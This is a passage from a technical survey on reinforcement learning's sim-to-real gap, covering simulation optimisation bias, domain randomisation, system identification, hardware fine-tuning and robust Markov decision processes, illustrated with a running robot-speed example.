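*Predict the Reward, Not the World* turns this argument into a test for when a choice is safe. If no option's estimated value is off by more than $\epsilon$, and the best option's true value exceeds the second best's by more than $2\epsilon$, then choosing the option with the highest estimated value still finds the best one. This condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. Suppose the simulator had a failure rate of 4% instead of 0%. It would value fast driving at 11.4, an error of 1.1. Slow driving's true lead is 1.74,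 less than twice that error, so the condition isn't met. The robot would still correctly choose to drive slowly, because the simulator misjudges only fast driving, and not by enough to reverse the order.

### Why optimising a policy makes the error worse

So far the robot has had only two policies to choose from. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches a very large number of policies and keeps those that score well in the simulator. A policy's simulated score is its real return plus the simulator's error, and the algorithm cannot separate the two, so its search will increase either one.

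Suppose a robot can take any of ten routes, each with a true value of 12, and the simulator's estimate for each route has a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The estimate for a route picked in advance is right on average, but the estimate for the route with the highest simulated score is too high by about 1.5 on average. This overestimate grows as the algorithm compares more routes, reaching about 2.5 with a hundred. It doesn't lead the robot to a worse route in this case, because all the routes are equally good.

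Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. In their setting, the physical parameters of the environment are random, and the algorithm trains on $n$ sampled versions of it. If $\hat J_n(\theta)$ is the average return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ over those versions, and $J(\theta)$ its average over all possible versions, the bias is

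$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \ge 0.$$

The bias is never negative, because an optimiser can fit its policy to the peculiarities of the samples. This holds even if the sampled parameters are correct on average. For the robot, suppose that the true failure rate is 5%, and that an engineer builds a single simulator from an estimate that is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. At 2% the robot learns to drive fast and the forecast is 14.5. At 8% it learns to drive slowly and the forecast is 12. The average forecast is 13.2, while the best single policy averages 12 over the two simulators, so the bias is about 1.2. On the real track, driving fast earns 10.26 and driving slowly earns 12, so the robot earns 11.1 on average, less than if it always drove slowly.

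Muratore and colleagues prove that this bias falls, on average, as the number of sampled environments grows. They assume that the real environment comes from the same distribution as the samples. If every simulator leaves out the same weak battery, training on more simulators will not reveal it.

When engineers fit the simulator to recorded data, it is most reliable in the situations encountered by the earlier policy that gathered the data, and optimisation leads the new policy away from them. Luo and colleagues give a version of the simulation lemma with a separate term for this shift, which grows with the difference between the two policies. The term's coefficient is so large that, at a discount factor of 0.95, the term exceeds the largest possible value unless the policies are almost identical, so the lemma gives no useful guarantee for a policy that has changed much.

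Biased data can still be better than too little data. Hemo and colleagues trained policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and for a puck-sliding task, again using an altered simulation as the simulator. Policies trained on a plain mixture of real and simulated data did better than those trained on the real data alone, but they stopped improving earlier than those trained with the bias correction. Hemo and colleagues attribute the earlier plateau to simulator errors that drew the policy towards actions that work less well in reality.

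Optimisation favours policies whose value the simulator overestimates. These errors show up once the robot is in use, because it earns less than predicted. Underestimates are harder to notice. If fast steps failed 10% of the time in the simulator but only 1% of the time on the track, the robot would drive slowly and earn exactly the 12 predicted. Driving fast would earn 4.8 more, but the robot could not learn this from driving slowly.

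## How far can better training environments and adaptation close the gap?

A simulator's errors bias what an agent learns in it, but engineers can correct many of those errors or train the agent to tolerate them. How much this helps depends on the size of the initial gap, which in tests on physical hardware has ranged from a few percentage points to complete failure.

### Measured gaps

Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, built a cheap test bench for networked devices, where small computers control equipment through sensors and actuators. A camera films a screen showing the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. A separate computer runs the agent and sends key presses through an emulated keyboard. The task is harmless but has some typical difficulties of real control: the picture is blurred and slightly distorted,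 each key press lasts 116 milliseconds, and the game carries on while the agent computes, whereas in the simulator it waits for every action.

Zhou and colleagues trained one agent in the simulator, one on camera images with the game still waiting for the agent, and one on the full real system. All three trained for 10 million steps using deep Q-learning, which represents the Q-function with a neural network. On the scale below, 0 is random play and 1 is the average human score.

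| Environment | Training time | Score of the agent trained there | Score of the simulator-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Camera images, game waits | 8.2 days | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Full real system | 19.1 days | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The simulator-trained agent fell from more than eleven times the human level to almost random play. The camera images alone were enough to cause this, although a person could easily play from them. Training on real hardware did not make the agents robust either. When Zhou and colleagues moved the cropped camera picture up by five pixels, the scores of both camera-trained agents dropped to about 0.02. The experiment covers one game, with one agent per environment, and used a standard algorithm with no measures to help transfer, so it shows how large the gap can be without such measures.

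At the other extreme, Aljalbout and colleagues describe four-legged robots that learned in simulation to cross difficult terrain, and racing drone controllers that learned in simulation and then beat human champions. According to *Physical AI*, walking policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomised dynamics and learned models of the motors, now routinely work on real robots without further training. Tasks that depend on contact, soft objects or vision usually still need some real data.

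Smaller gaps are harder to measure because the simulated and real tests are rarely the same. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) reports 66 real trials in which Spot, a four-legged robot, searched for objects indoors using a method that relies on pretrained vision models, not reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 45.5% of them, compared with a reported 53.9% in simulation. Undetected glass walls and the camera's short depth range were among the likely causes. But the simulated benchmark contained only medium and large objects, while the real test also included small ones such as a whiteboard marker. Without the small objects, the real success rate was 25 out of 48, or 52%, so most of the apparent gap may come from the choice of objects.

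Simulators can overestimate or underestimate real performance. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, all five policies scored higher in simulation than on the real robot. In *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes in simulation, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success. In both papers, the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot, but this is weak evidence because the first compared only five policies and the second only three.

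### Domain randomisation

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which means training one policy over many simulator settings. An engineer first chooses the uncertain parameters, such as friction, mass, delay or lighting, and a range for each. At the start of every training episode, the simulator draws a new setting $\xi$ from a distribution $\nu$ over these ranges. The policy acts in that setting until the episode ends, and the learning algorithm then adjusts it to increase its average return over all the settings:

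$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right].$$

Here $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in setting $\xi$. After training, the engineer puts the policy on the real machine unchanged.

Older methods fixed a set of simulators before training began, as *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) notes, while domain randomisation typically draws new ones for each episode. The number of simulators also matters. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, one trained in 128 randomised simulations running in parallel and the other in 8,192. The two did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the policy trained in 128 was less stable and earned much less reward.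 This is consistent with Muratore and colleagues' finding that an optimiser overfits to a small sample of environments.

Engineers can randomise more than physical constants during training. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) varies the friction, pushes the robot at random, makes joints lose torque and removes patches from the depth images. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents that use software tools, training them with noisy text and temporary errors instead of sensor noise and faulty motors.

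The running example shows that the timing of the random draws can change which policy wins. Suppose that the failure rate $f$ of a fast step is 0 or 10% with equal probability. If the simulator draws $f$ once per episode, the average value of driving fast is

$$\tfrac12\,(20 + 6.90) = 13.45,$$

which beats the 12 from driving slowly. If it draws $f$ again at every step, each fast step has a 5% chance of failure whatever happened before. Fast driving is then worth only 10.26, and slow driving wins.

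The average failure rate is 5% in both cases, but the values differ because a robot that never fails keeps earning rewards indefinitely, which more than makes up for the early failures in the other half of the episodes. The average return across environments is therefore not the same as the return in the average environment.

This can mislead a robot even when the range is centred on the true failure rate. If the real rate is a constant 5%, a policy trained with a rate of either 0 or 10%, drawn once per episode, will drive fast and earn 10.26, although it could have earned 12. The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. If $f$ is instead drawn uniformly from the whole interval between 0 and 10%, the average value of fast driving falls to 11.2, and the robot learns to drive slowly.

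### When does randomisation work in theory?

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove limits on how much a policy trained on randomised simulators loses compared with the best policy for the real environment. They consider undiscounted episodes of $H$ steps and assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return. They also assume that training draws from $M$ simulators with equal probability, that the real environment is one of them, and that the agent can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average.

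The argument starts from a reference policy that loses at most $C$ in every simulator, and therefore at most $C$ on average. The randomised policy has the highest average return of all policies, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses over the $M$ simulators add up to at most $MC$. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the real environment is at most $MC$.

It remains to find a good reference policy. Chen and colleagues construct one that tries actions whose effects differ between the simulators, rules out those that do not match what it observes, and then acts optimally in the one that is left. If all the simulators are clearly distinguishable, the total loss grows only like $\log^3 H$. If some are nearly identical, the policy may never find out which one is real, but a different construction still limits the loss to roughly

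$$D\sqrt{M^3 H}.$$

Total reward can grow in proportion to the episode length $H$, so in both cases the loss per step goes to zero as $H$ grows. Both constructions depend on memory, because a policy that sees only the current state cannot identify its environment. In the worst case, such a policy's loss per step does not go to zero.

With continuous parameters such as friction, there are infinitely many simulators. The bound then includes a factor of one divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. If only one draw in a thousand is close, this factor is 1,000, so a very wide range gives a weak guarantee. A wide range also has practical drawbacks. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) notes that randomisation makes policies conservative and that engineers have to tune the ranges.

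The running example violates one of the assumptions because a failed robot can never return to work. Memory doesn't help the robot either, because only a failure would reveal a high failure rate, and after a failure the robot has no decisions left to make. It therefore drives fast, and if $f$ is really 10% it earns 6.9 instead of 12. Chen and colleagues show that when agents cannot recover from their mistakes, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$, so longer episodes do not help.

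Their proofs also require a finite number of actions, whereas motor commands are usually continuous. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for continuous control, but only when the next state is a linear function of the present state and the command, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) overlooks this result when it states that all known bounds for domain randomisation require a finite number of actions.

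Fujinami and colleagues first estimate the system's parameters from $N$ real experiments. The simplest controller treats this estimate as the truth. Domain randomisation instead minimises the average cost over a region of parameters around the estimate. With high probability and enough data, its cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most

$$\frac{c}{N} + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(VS) + \text{terms that shrink faster than } 1/N,$$

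where $V$ is the covariance of the randomised parameters, $S$ measures how sensitive the cost is to errors in them, and $c$ depends on the system and the required confidence. If the engineer keeps the range fixed, the second term remains however much data there is. Fujinami and colleagues therefore shrink the range as the estimate improves. The excess cost then falls at the best possible rate, the same as for the simple controller.

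Randomisation should have an advantage when data are scarce. In one example from Fujinami and colleagues, the true system multiplies its state by 1.05 at every step unless the controller intervenes, but the estimate is 1.01. The controller designed for the estimate reduces the factor by only 0.042, to about 1.008, so the state still grows without limit. In simulations of a system with three state variables, randomised controllers achieved stability with fewer experiments than controllers designed for the estimate alone. Fujinami and colleagues could not prove this advantage, and their theorem requires more data for randomisation than for the controller designed for the estimate alone. Their theory does not cover real systems that are nonlinear or otherwise differ in form from the model.

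### Fitting the simulator to the machine

Randomisation accepts that a parameter is uncertain, whereas system identification tries to measure it. In *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), the researchers hold a legged robot in the air, move its joints and record the angles. They replay the same commands in 4,096 parallel simulations, each with different parameters $p$, and compute the error

$$\ell(p) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\|q_i^{\text{real}} - q_i^{\text{sim}}(p)\right\|^2,$$

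where $q_i$ is the vector of joint angles at time step $i$. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for the parameters with the smallest error. Each joint has four (inertia, two kinds of friction and an offset in its position), and the robot as a whole has one command delay, which makes 49 parameters for a robot with twelve joints. The researchers then train a walking policy in the fitted simulator and run it on the robot without further learning.

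Many projects combine measurement and randomisation. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a project on robot hands, fits the stiffness and damping of each joint to recorded motions. It still randomises the dynamics during training, with wider ranges for the mass and friction of the objects the hand will hold. This seems sensible, because the robot can be measured and the objects may be new each time.

If time on the real machine is limited, measuring its parameters may help more than training over a wider range of them. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches on a pendulum, with a second simulation in place of the real system. A few measurement runs closed most of the gap. Once any data from the "real" pendulum were available, policies trained at the estimated parameters did better than policies trained over a wider range. A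 broad range that contained the true system did not make up for missing measurements, just as the range from 0 to 10% could lead the robot to the wrong speed. Fujinami and colleagues, by contrast, found that randomisation around the estimate helped when data were scarce, both on a simulated pendulum and on their linear system. How much randomisation adds to a rough measurement is therefore unsettled.

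Measuring some parameters takes many trials and causes failures. The right speed for the robot depends on whether $f$ is above 3.5%. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate has to be accurate to within 1.5 percentage points. Getting two standard errors within that margin takes about 840 fast steps, during which the robot would break down about 42 times.

The data must also contain the right information, and recordings of slow driving contain none about fast steps. A similar problem arises when two parameters affect the recorded motion in nearly the same way, because the fit cannot separate them. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* addresses this by choosing test motions in which each parameter has a distinct effect. In simulated tests on two walking robots and a small drone, these motions gave more accurate parameter estimates and policies that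 transferred better.

No choice of parameters will help if the simulator leaves out the relevant physics. In that case, researchers can train a neural network to predict the difference between simulation and reality, and add its output to the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a fast quadrotor for which a network learned the aerodynamic forces that the standard model missed. Real-to-sim methods build the simulated scene itself from real data, often camera images. They can recover shapes and appearance well, but how objects move is harder to infer, particularly when nothing in the images moves them, because a drawer that stays shut, for example, looks much like a solid panel.

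A compromise between fitting and randomising is to fit the randomisation range to recorded data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) credits Fickinger and colleagues with proving that this method is statistically consistent, meaning roughly that its estimate converges to the right answer as the data grow.

### Policies that infer their environment

Some policies carry out a kind of system identification while they run. Rapid motor adaptation starts in simulation, where the exact friction, payload and motor strength are known. It trains a network to summarise these parameters in a short list of numbers, and a policy that takes the numbers as an extra input. On the real robot the parameters are unknown, so another network estimates the summary from recent states and actions. If the ground becomes slippery, the estimate changes and the policy behaves differently, without any new training.

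Such a policy could earn more than any policy that ignores the evidence. Suppose again that $f$ is 0 or 10% for a whole episode, but that wheel slip during a single slow step now reveals which. After that step, the robot drives fast if $f$ is 0 and slowly if it is 10%, for an average value of 16. Counting the slow step, the total is

$$0.6 + 0.95 \times 16 = 15.8,$$

compared with 13.45 for always driving fast.

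Ordinary behaviour may not produce such evidence. *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026) therefore trains robots to seek out information about their own bodies while learning to predict their physical characteristics. This approach resembles the reference policy in Chen and colleagues' proof, which also begins with informative actions.

A policy can infer a parameter only if it stays the same for long enough. How often training randomizes a parameter should therefore depend on whether the policy should adapt to it or ignore it. A robot's payload usually stays the same for a while, so it makes sense to draw it once per episode and let the policy adapt. The background colour is irrelevant, so the policy should learn to ignore it. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that changing the visual conditions in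 every frame worked better than changing them once per episode. On the real robot, changing them in every frame raised success rates by up to about 13% for the background and by 3–8% for the camera position.

### Fine-tuning on hardware

When the simulator still has errors that nobody has modelled, the policy can keep learning on the real machine. In more than 100 training runs on three robots, As and colleagues studied how to do this reliably. A Franka robot arm had to find and lift a cube using camera images, a Unitree Go1 had to follow joystick commands, and a remote-controlled race car had to park at a given spot. All three policies did worse on the real robot than in simulation. The arm often failed to grasp the cube, and the car overshot its target.

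They used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that trains two neural networks. The critic estimates the Q-function from a store of past transitions, and the actor is the policy, which the algorithm shifts towards actions with high estimated Q-values. Simply continuing this process on the real robot can destroy what the policy has learned. The critic was trained in the simulator, so it overestimates the value of some actions under the real dynamics. The actor then chooses those actions more often and reaches states with little data, where the critic is even less accurate.

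As and colleagues interrupt this spiral by giving the critic time to correct itself before the actor changes. Suppose that each critic update multiplies the critic's error $e$ by at most $q<1$, and that the actor waits for $m$ such updates. The resulting error in the actor's update is then at most

$$\beta\,\kappa\,q^{m}\,e,$$

where $\beta$ is the actor's step size and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the actor reacts to the critic. If $q$ were 0.9, waiting for 20 updates instead of one would reduce the remaining error from 90% to 12%. The formula rests on a linear approximation near the critic's equilibrium, so it explains the remedy better than it predicts the size of the effect.

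They tested the following choices on the real robots, with three random seeds for each setting:

| Design choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Update the actor once per 20 critic updates, with a lower learning rate | Learning improved the policy on all three robots; with equally frequent updates it was unstable and brought no improvement |
| Collect data with the unchanged simulator policy before learning starts | Prevented a drop in performance on the Go1 and the car; the arm did not need it |
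| Reuse real data from earlier training runs, then gradually phase them out | Faster learning on all three robots |

Keeping simulator data also stabilised the early phase, as long as the share of real data gradually rose to 100%. Hemo and colleagues had found that a fixed share of simulated data leaves a permanent bias, and phasing the data out avoids this.

With the full recipe, the arm grasped the cube almost every time after about ten minutes of training. The agent that learned Breakout from scratch on real hardware needed 19 days to reach half the human level. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that a simulator can save a lot of training time even when the policy trained in it does not transfer well.

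The Go1 result is weaker evidence about the reality gap because As and colleagues deliberately restricted the commands in the robot's simulated training to leave something to learn. With the full range of commands, the simulator policy transferred well on its own. People also had to reset the robots after every episode and step in for safety. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), which adapts policies for legged robots in dynamics learned from real data, likewise leaves safe data collection to future work.

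When the fast robot learns on hardware, it learns from breakdowns. Suppose it was trained in a simulator that had no failures, starts with Q-values of 20 for a fast step and 19.6 for a slow one, and updates them by Q-learning with a step size of 0.1. The first failure lowers the value of a fast step to 18.1, so the robot switches to driving slowly. But the value of a slow step, also learned in the simulator, is much too high. After about 44 slow steps it too has fallen below 18.1, and the robot starts driving fast again. It will have more breakdowns before both values are close to correct.

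### Do these methods make robust and federated learning unnecessary?

There is a good case that better training environments and adaptation can close the gap. If engineers can measure a parameter, they have no reason to prepare for values it does not take. If a policy can infer the unmeasured parameters from its own recent experience, each robot in a team can run the same policy and adapt to its own conditions without exchanging anything with the others. A robot that fails on 1% of fast steps would drive fast and one that fails on 5% would drive slowly, provided each had a safe way to learn its own failure rate. Lee and colleagues' experiment with two robot arms is some evidence for this, since a small model fitted to each arm restored most of the success lost on the second arm. The best-known successes of simulation training, in walking and drone racing, came from better simulators and randomisation.

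The case for these methods is weaker when the real environment lies outside the range used in training. If an engineer randomises $f$ between 0 and 3%, the robot will always learn to drive fast, however many simulators it trains in. Giving it a memory does not help, because training contained no situation in which slow driving was better. Both Chen and colleagues and Fujinami and colleagues assume that the real environment lies within the training range. Engineers can widen the ranges of parameters they know about, but they cannot do this for effects that the simulator leaves out.

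Measurement and fine-tuning can correct such errors, but more machines require more of both. If each of 100 robots had to measure its own failure rate as precisely as in the example, the team would have about 4,200 breakdowns. Pooling the data would reduce this number if the robots' failure rates were similar, which is one of the main arguments for federated learning.

Conditions can also change after they are measured. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that wear alters the stiffness and play of a robot's joints, and that temperature affects its motors, sensors and batteries. Suppose a robot correctly measures a failure rate of 2% and drives fast, but wear later raises the rate to 5%. The value of its policy drops from 14.5 to 10.3, while driving slowly would still earn 12. The first few breakdowns would hardly reveal the change, because some breakdowns would also occur at a rate of 2%.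 A policy that adapts continuously could react sooner, but only if the wear had a detectable effect before the robot failed.

Even with a well-chosen range, maximising the average may not be the right objective. When the failure rate is drawn once per episode as either 0 or 10%, domain randomisation selects fast driving because its average value is higher, although a robot with the 10% failure rate earns only 6.9. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a breakdown is and how many robots share the risk. An operator with a thousand cheap robots may be content with the average, while the owner of a single expensive one may prefer the certain 12.

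## What does training for the worst case buy, and what does it cost?

Robust reinforcement learning suits the owner who prefers the certain 12. Domain randomisation maximises a policy's average return over a range of environments, whereas a robust method maximises its lowest return over a set of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ V^{\pi,P}(s).$$

Here $V^{\pi,P}$ is the value function of policy $\pi$ under the transition kernel $P$, and the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the kernels the designer wants to guard against. A Markov decision process with such a set in place of a single kernel is called a robust Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to 1973. Most current work builds on two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, who solved these problems by repeatedly applying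 a modified Bellman equation.

The set usually contains all kernels within some distance $\sigma$, the radius, of a nominal kernel $P^0$, such as the simulator's. Grand-Clément describes the problem as a game in which the designer chooses a policy and an adversary, "Nature", then picks the kernel in the set that gives this policy the lowest value. The adversary is a way of calculating this worst-case value and doesn't imply that the real environment is hostile. The policy is guaranteed to achieve at least this value only if the real kernel lies in the set.

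A radius limits how far the transition probabilities may shift, whatever the cause. Unlike domain randomisation, a robust method can therefore cover effects that nobody thought to model, such as a drop in battery voltage. The effects must only move the robot between states already in the model, and must shift the probabilities by no more than the radius.

### Why the adversary chooses separately for each state and action

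Most methods assume that the adversary can set the next-state probabilities for each state and action without regard to its choices elsewhere. The name for this assumption is $(s,a)$-rectangularity, and it makes the uncertainty set a product of many small sets:

$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{s,a}\,\mathcal{U}_{s,a},\qquad \mathcal{U}_{s,a}=\left\{p : D\big(p,\,P^0(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\sigma\right\},$$

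where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. A weaker version, $s$-rectangularity, lets the adversary's choices for different actions in one state depend on each other, but still keeps the states separate.

Without any such assumption, even the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm handles all large cases in reasonable time. In Grand-Clément's proof, one can picture a traveller moving between $n$ rooms. The traveller earns 1 at home and 0 elsewhere, and makes no decisions. The adversary sets the probability of walking through each door, but its choices for different rooms are linked because the probabilities of entering any given room, summed over all the rooms the traveller could come from, must equal 1.

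This restriction implies that the traveller gets home in $n$ steps or fewer on average. The adversary does the most harm by keeping him away. The value cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it reaches that bound only if he returns after exactly $n$ steps every time, which is possible only if some round trip passes through every room once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so computing the worst-case value is at least as hard.

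### The robust Bellman operator

Under rectangularity the large minimisation splits into a small one for each state and action. In the form that Chi and colleagues give, the robust Bellman operator turns one estimate of the Q-function into the next:

$$(\mathcal{T}^{\sigma}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s'),\qquad V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The only change from the ordinary operator is the minimum. Repeated application converges to the best worst-case Q-function because the operator is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together. Suppose that $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ by at most $d$ in every entry. The corresponding values $V_1$ and $V_2$ then also differ by at most $d$. Let $p_2$ be the adversary's best choice against $V_2$. The adversary could use the same choice against $V_1$, so

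$$\min_p\, p\cdot V_1 \;\le\; p_2\cdot V_1 \;\le\; p_2\cdot V_2 + d \;=\; \min_p\, p\cdot V_2 + d.$$

The middle step holds because probabilities add up to 1. Exchanging the roles gives the opposite inequality, so after discounting, the two results differ by at most $\gamma d$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, about 14 rounds halve the error. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that contracting operators of this kind do not exist without rectangularity.

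The minimum depends on how $D$ measures distance. The most common choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. It equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so an adversary with radius $\sigma$ can move up to $\sigma$ of the probability.

Moving an amount $m$ from next state $x$ to next state $y$ lowers the expected value by $m\,(V(x)-V(y))$. The adversary therefore does most harm by taking probability from the best next state and giving it to the worst state. As long as the best next state has a probability of at least $\sigma$, the result is

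$$\min_p\, p\cdot V = P^0\cdot V-\sigma\,(V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{worst}}).$$

If the best next state has less, the adversary empties it and continues with the next best. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula from Iyengar's work that covers both cases:

$$\min_p\, p\cdot V=\max_{\alpha}\left\{P^0\cdot\min(V,\alpha)-\sigma\,(\alpha-V_{\text{worst}})\right\}.$$

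The adversary removes probability from outcomes with values above $\alpha$. A computer then only has to search over this one number instead of all distributions.

### What caution earns and costs the robot

Suppose fast steps never fail in the simulator, but the designer lets the adversary move up to 5% of their probability (a radius of 0.05) from the working state to the failed state, which is worth 0. The worst-case value of driving fast then satisfies $V = 1+0.95\,(V-0.05V)$, which gives 10.26. A radius of 0.10 gives 6.90. If the adversary cannot change slow steps, driving slowly is still worth 12, so the robust robot drives slowly at both radii. A robot that trusted the simulator would drive fast.

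If the real failure rate is 5%, the robust robot earns 12, while driving fast would earn 10.26. If the rate is 2%, driving fast would earn 14.49, or 2.49 more than the robust robot. If the simulator was right, driving fast would earn 8 more. The robot's behaviour depends only on whether the radius is above or below the threshold of about 3.5%. With a radius of 0.03, it would drive fast with a guaranteed value of 12.7, but that guarantee would not apply on a track with a 5% failure rate.

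The designer also has to decide where the adversary may act. Much of the theory uses one radius for all states and actions. In this example, the adversary could then make slow steps fail 5% of the time too, which lowers the value of driving slowly to 6.15. Both speeds would carry the same worst-case risk and fast driving would still earn more reward per step, so the robust robot would drive fast at every radius and gain no protection. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) allows a different radius for each state and action. The robot needs this flexibility, but the designer has to know beforehand that slow steps are safer.

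### Contamination, chi-square and KL sets

Other distances allow the adversary different changes. In a contamination set, the next state follows the nominal kernel with probability $1-R$ and any distribution the adversary chooses with probability $R$. The minimum expected value is $(1-R)\,P^0\cdot V+R\,V_{\text{worst}}$. The adversary takes probability from every next state in proportion to its nominal probability, instead of taking it from the highest-value states first.

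Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler (KL) sets measure changes relative to the nominal probabilities:

$$D_{\chi^2}(p,P^0)=\sum_{s'}\frac{(p(s')-P^0(s'))^2}{P^0(s')},\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p,P^0)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{P^0(s')}.$$

For a chi-square set, the worst-case expected value is the ordinary expected value minus the square root of $\sigma$ times the variance, both computed after capping the values at the $\alpha$ that makes the result largest. For a KL set, the formula gives exponentially more weight to next states with low values.

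Measuring relative changes makes it hard for the adversary to turn a rare event into a common one, and impossible for it to create an event that never occurs in the simulator. The next table shows how large a set's radius must be for the set to include a real failure rate of 5%.

| Failure rate in the simulator | Total variation | Contamination | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.16 |
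| 0.1% | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.050 | none is enough | none is enough |

If failures never occur in the simulator, a robot that guards against a KL or chi-square set of any size will value fast driving at 20 and drive fast. These sets make sense when the simulator includes every relevant event and only the frequencies are uncertain. Total variation and contamination sets also cover events that the simulator leaves out.

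None of the four accounts for the distance between states, so the deterministic arm's one-millimetre error already requires a total variation radius of 1, which lets the adversary send the arm anywhere. Wasserstein sets suit such machines better because they also count how far probability moves. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the alternatives, though most of the results on data requirements concern the other sets.

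### Training against a learned adversary

The robust Bellman operator goes through every state and action, which is infeasible for a robot that steers by camera images. In deep reinforcement learning, engineers can instead train a second neural network as the adversary. It pushes the robot, changes the friction or weakens a motor, within limits that replace the radius. The engineers alternate between training the controller to raise its return against the current adversary and training the adversary to lower that return.

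Training against a learned adversary gives up the worst-case guarantee. The robust Bellman operator computes the true minimum over the uncertainty set, but a trained adversary applies only the disturbances it has discovered, so a controller that withstands those may still fail against others. Training the controller and adversary in turns may also settle on a poor pair. Grand-Clément shows in a small example that the return need be neither concave in the policy nor convex in the transition kernel, so small improvements on each side need not lead to the best worst-case return.

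### How large should the radius be?

When the nominal kernel is estimated from recorded data, the uncertainty set can be built from confidence intervals around the estimated transition probabilities. The set contains all kernels inside the intervals, which are wider for transitions with few observations. If the set contains the true kernel with a probability of 95%, then the robust policy earns at least its worst-case value with a probability of at least 95%. Grand-Clément sets the proof as an exercise. It follows because, whenever the true kernel is in the set, the true return cannot be below the minimum over the set.

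If the robot takes 84 fast steps without a failure, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for its failure rate falls just below 3.5%, which is low enough for even a cautious designer to let it drive fast. But if the true failure rate is 2%, only 18% of such runs would be free of failures, so most robots would have to collect much more data before the designer let them drive fast.

However, the data have to come from the real track. More simulated steps would only shrink the intervals around the simulator's own transition kernel, until the robust policy matched the ordinary one. Without real data, designers must choose the radius by judging how inaccurate the simulator could be.

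Yang and colleagues study the long-run average reward per step, without discounting, for total variation sets. They define the nominal bias span $H_0$ as the largest difference that the starting state makes to the total reward, and prove that the best worst-case average reward is at most $\sigma H_0$ below the best nominal one. If a loss of that order is acceptable, the designer can use ordinary learning instead of robust training.

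The original robot breaks one of their assumptions because it can never leave the failed state. Suppose a mechanic repairs a failed robot with a probability of 5% per step. With no failures in the simulator, fast driving earns 1 per step, and a robot that starts in the failed state misses 20 steps' reward on average, so $H_0$ is 20. With a radius of 0.01 on all transitions, the loss is at most $0.01\times20=0.2$ per step. The adversary reaches this limit by making 1% of fast steps fail and lowering the repair rate to 4%, so the robot works 80% of the time and earns 0.8 per step. Most of the loss comes from the added failures, because the robot would still earn only 0.83 if the repair rate stayed at 5%.

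A softer alternative replaces the hard limit with a penalty. The adversary may choose any kernel, but each departure from the nominal one adds to the agent's return, with a weight $\beta$ that the designer sets. For total variation, this caps the value of every next state at $\beta$ above the lowest. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, found that policies trained with penalties performed much like those trained with a hard set. The computation is also easier with total variation or KL penalties, because the minimum has a closed formula, but $\beta$ is as hard to choose as a radius.

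### How much data does robustness need?

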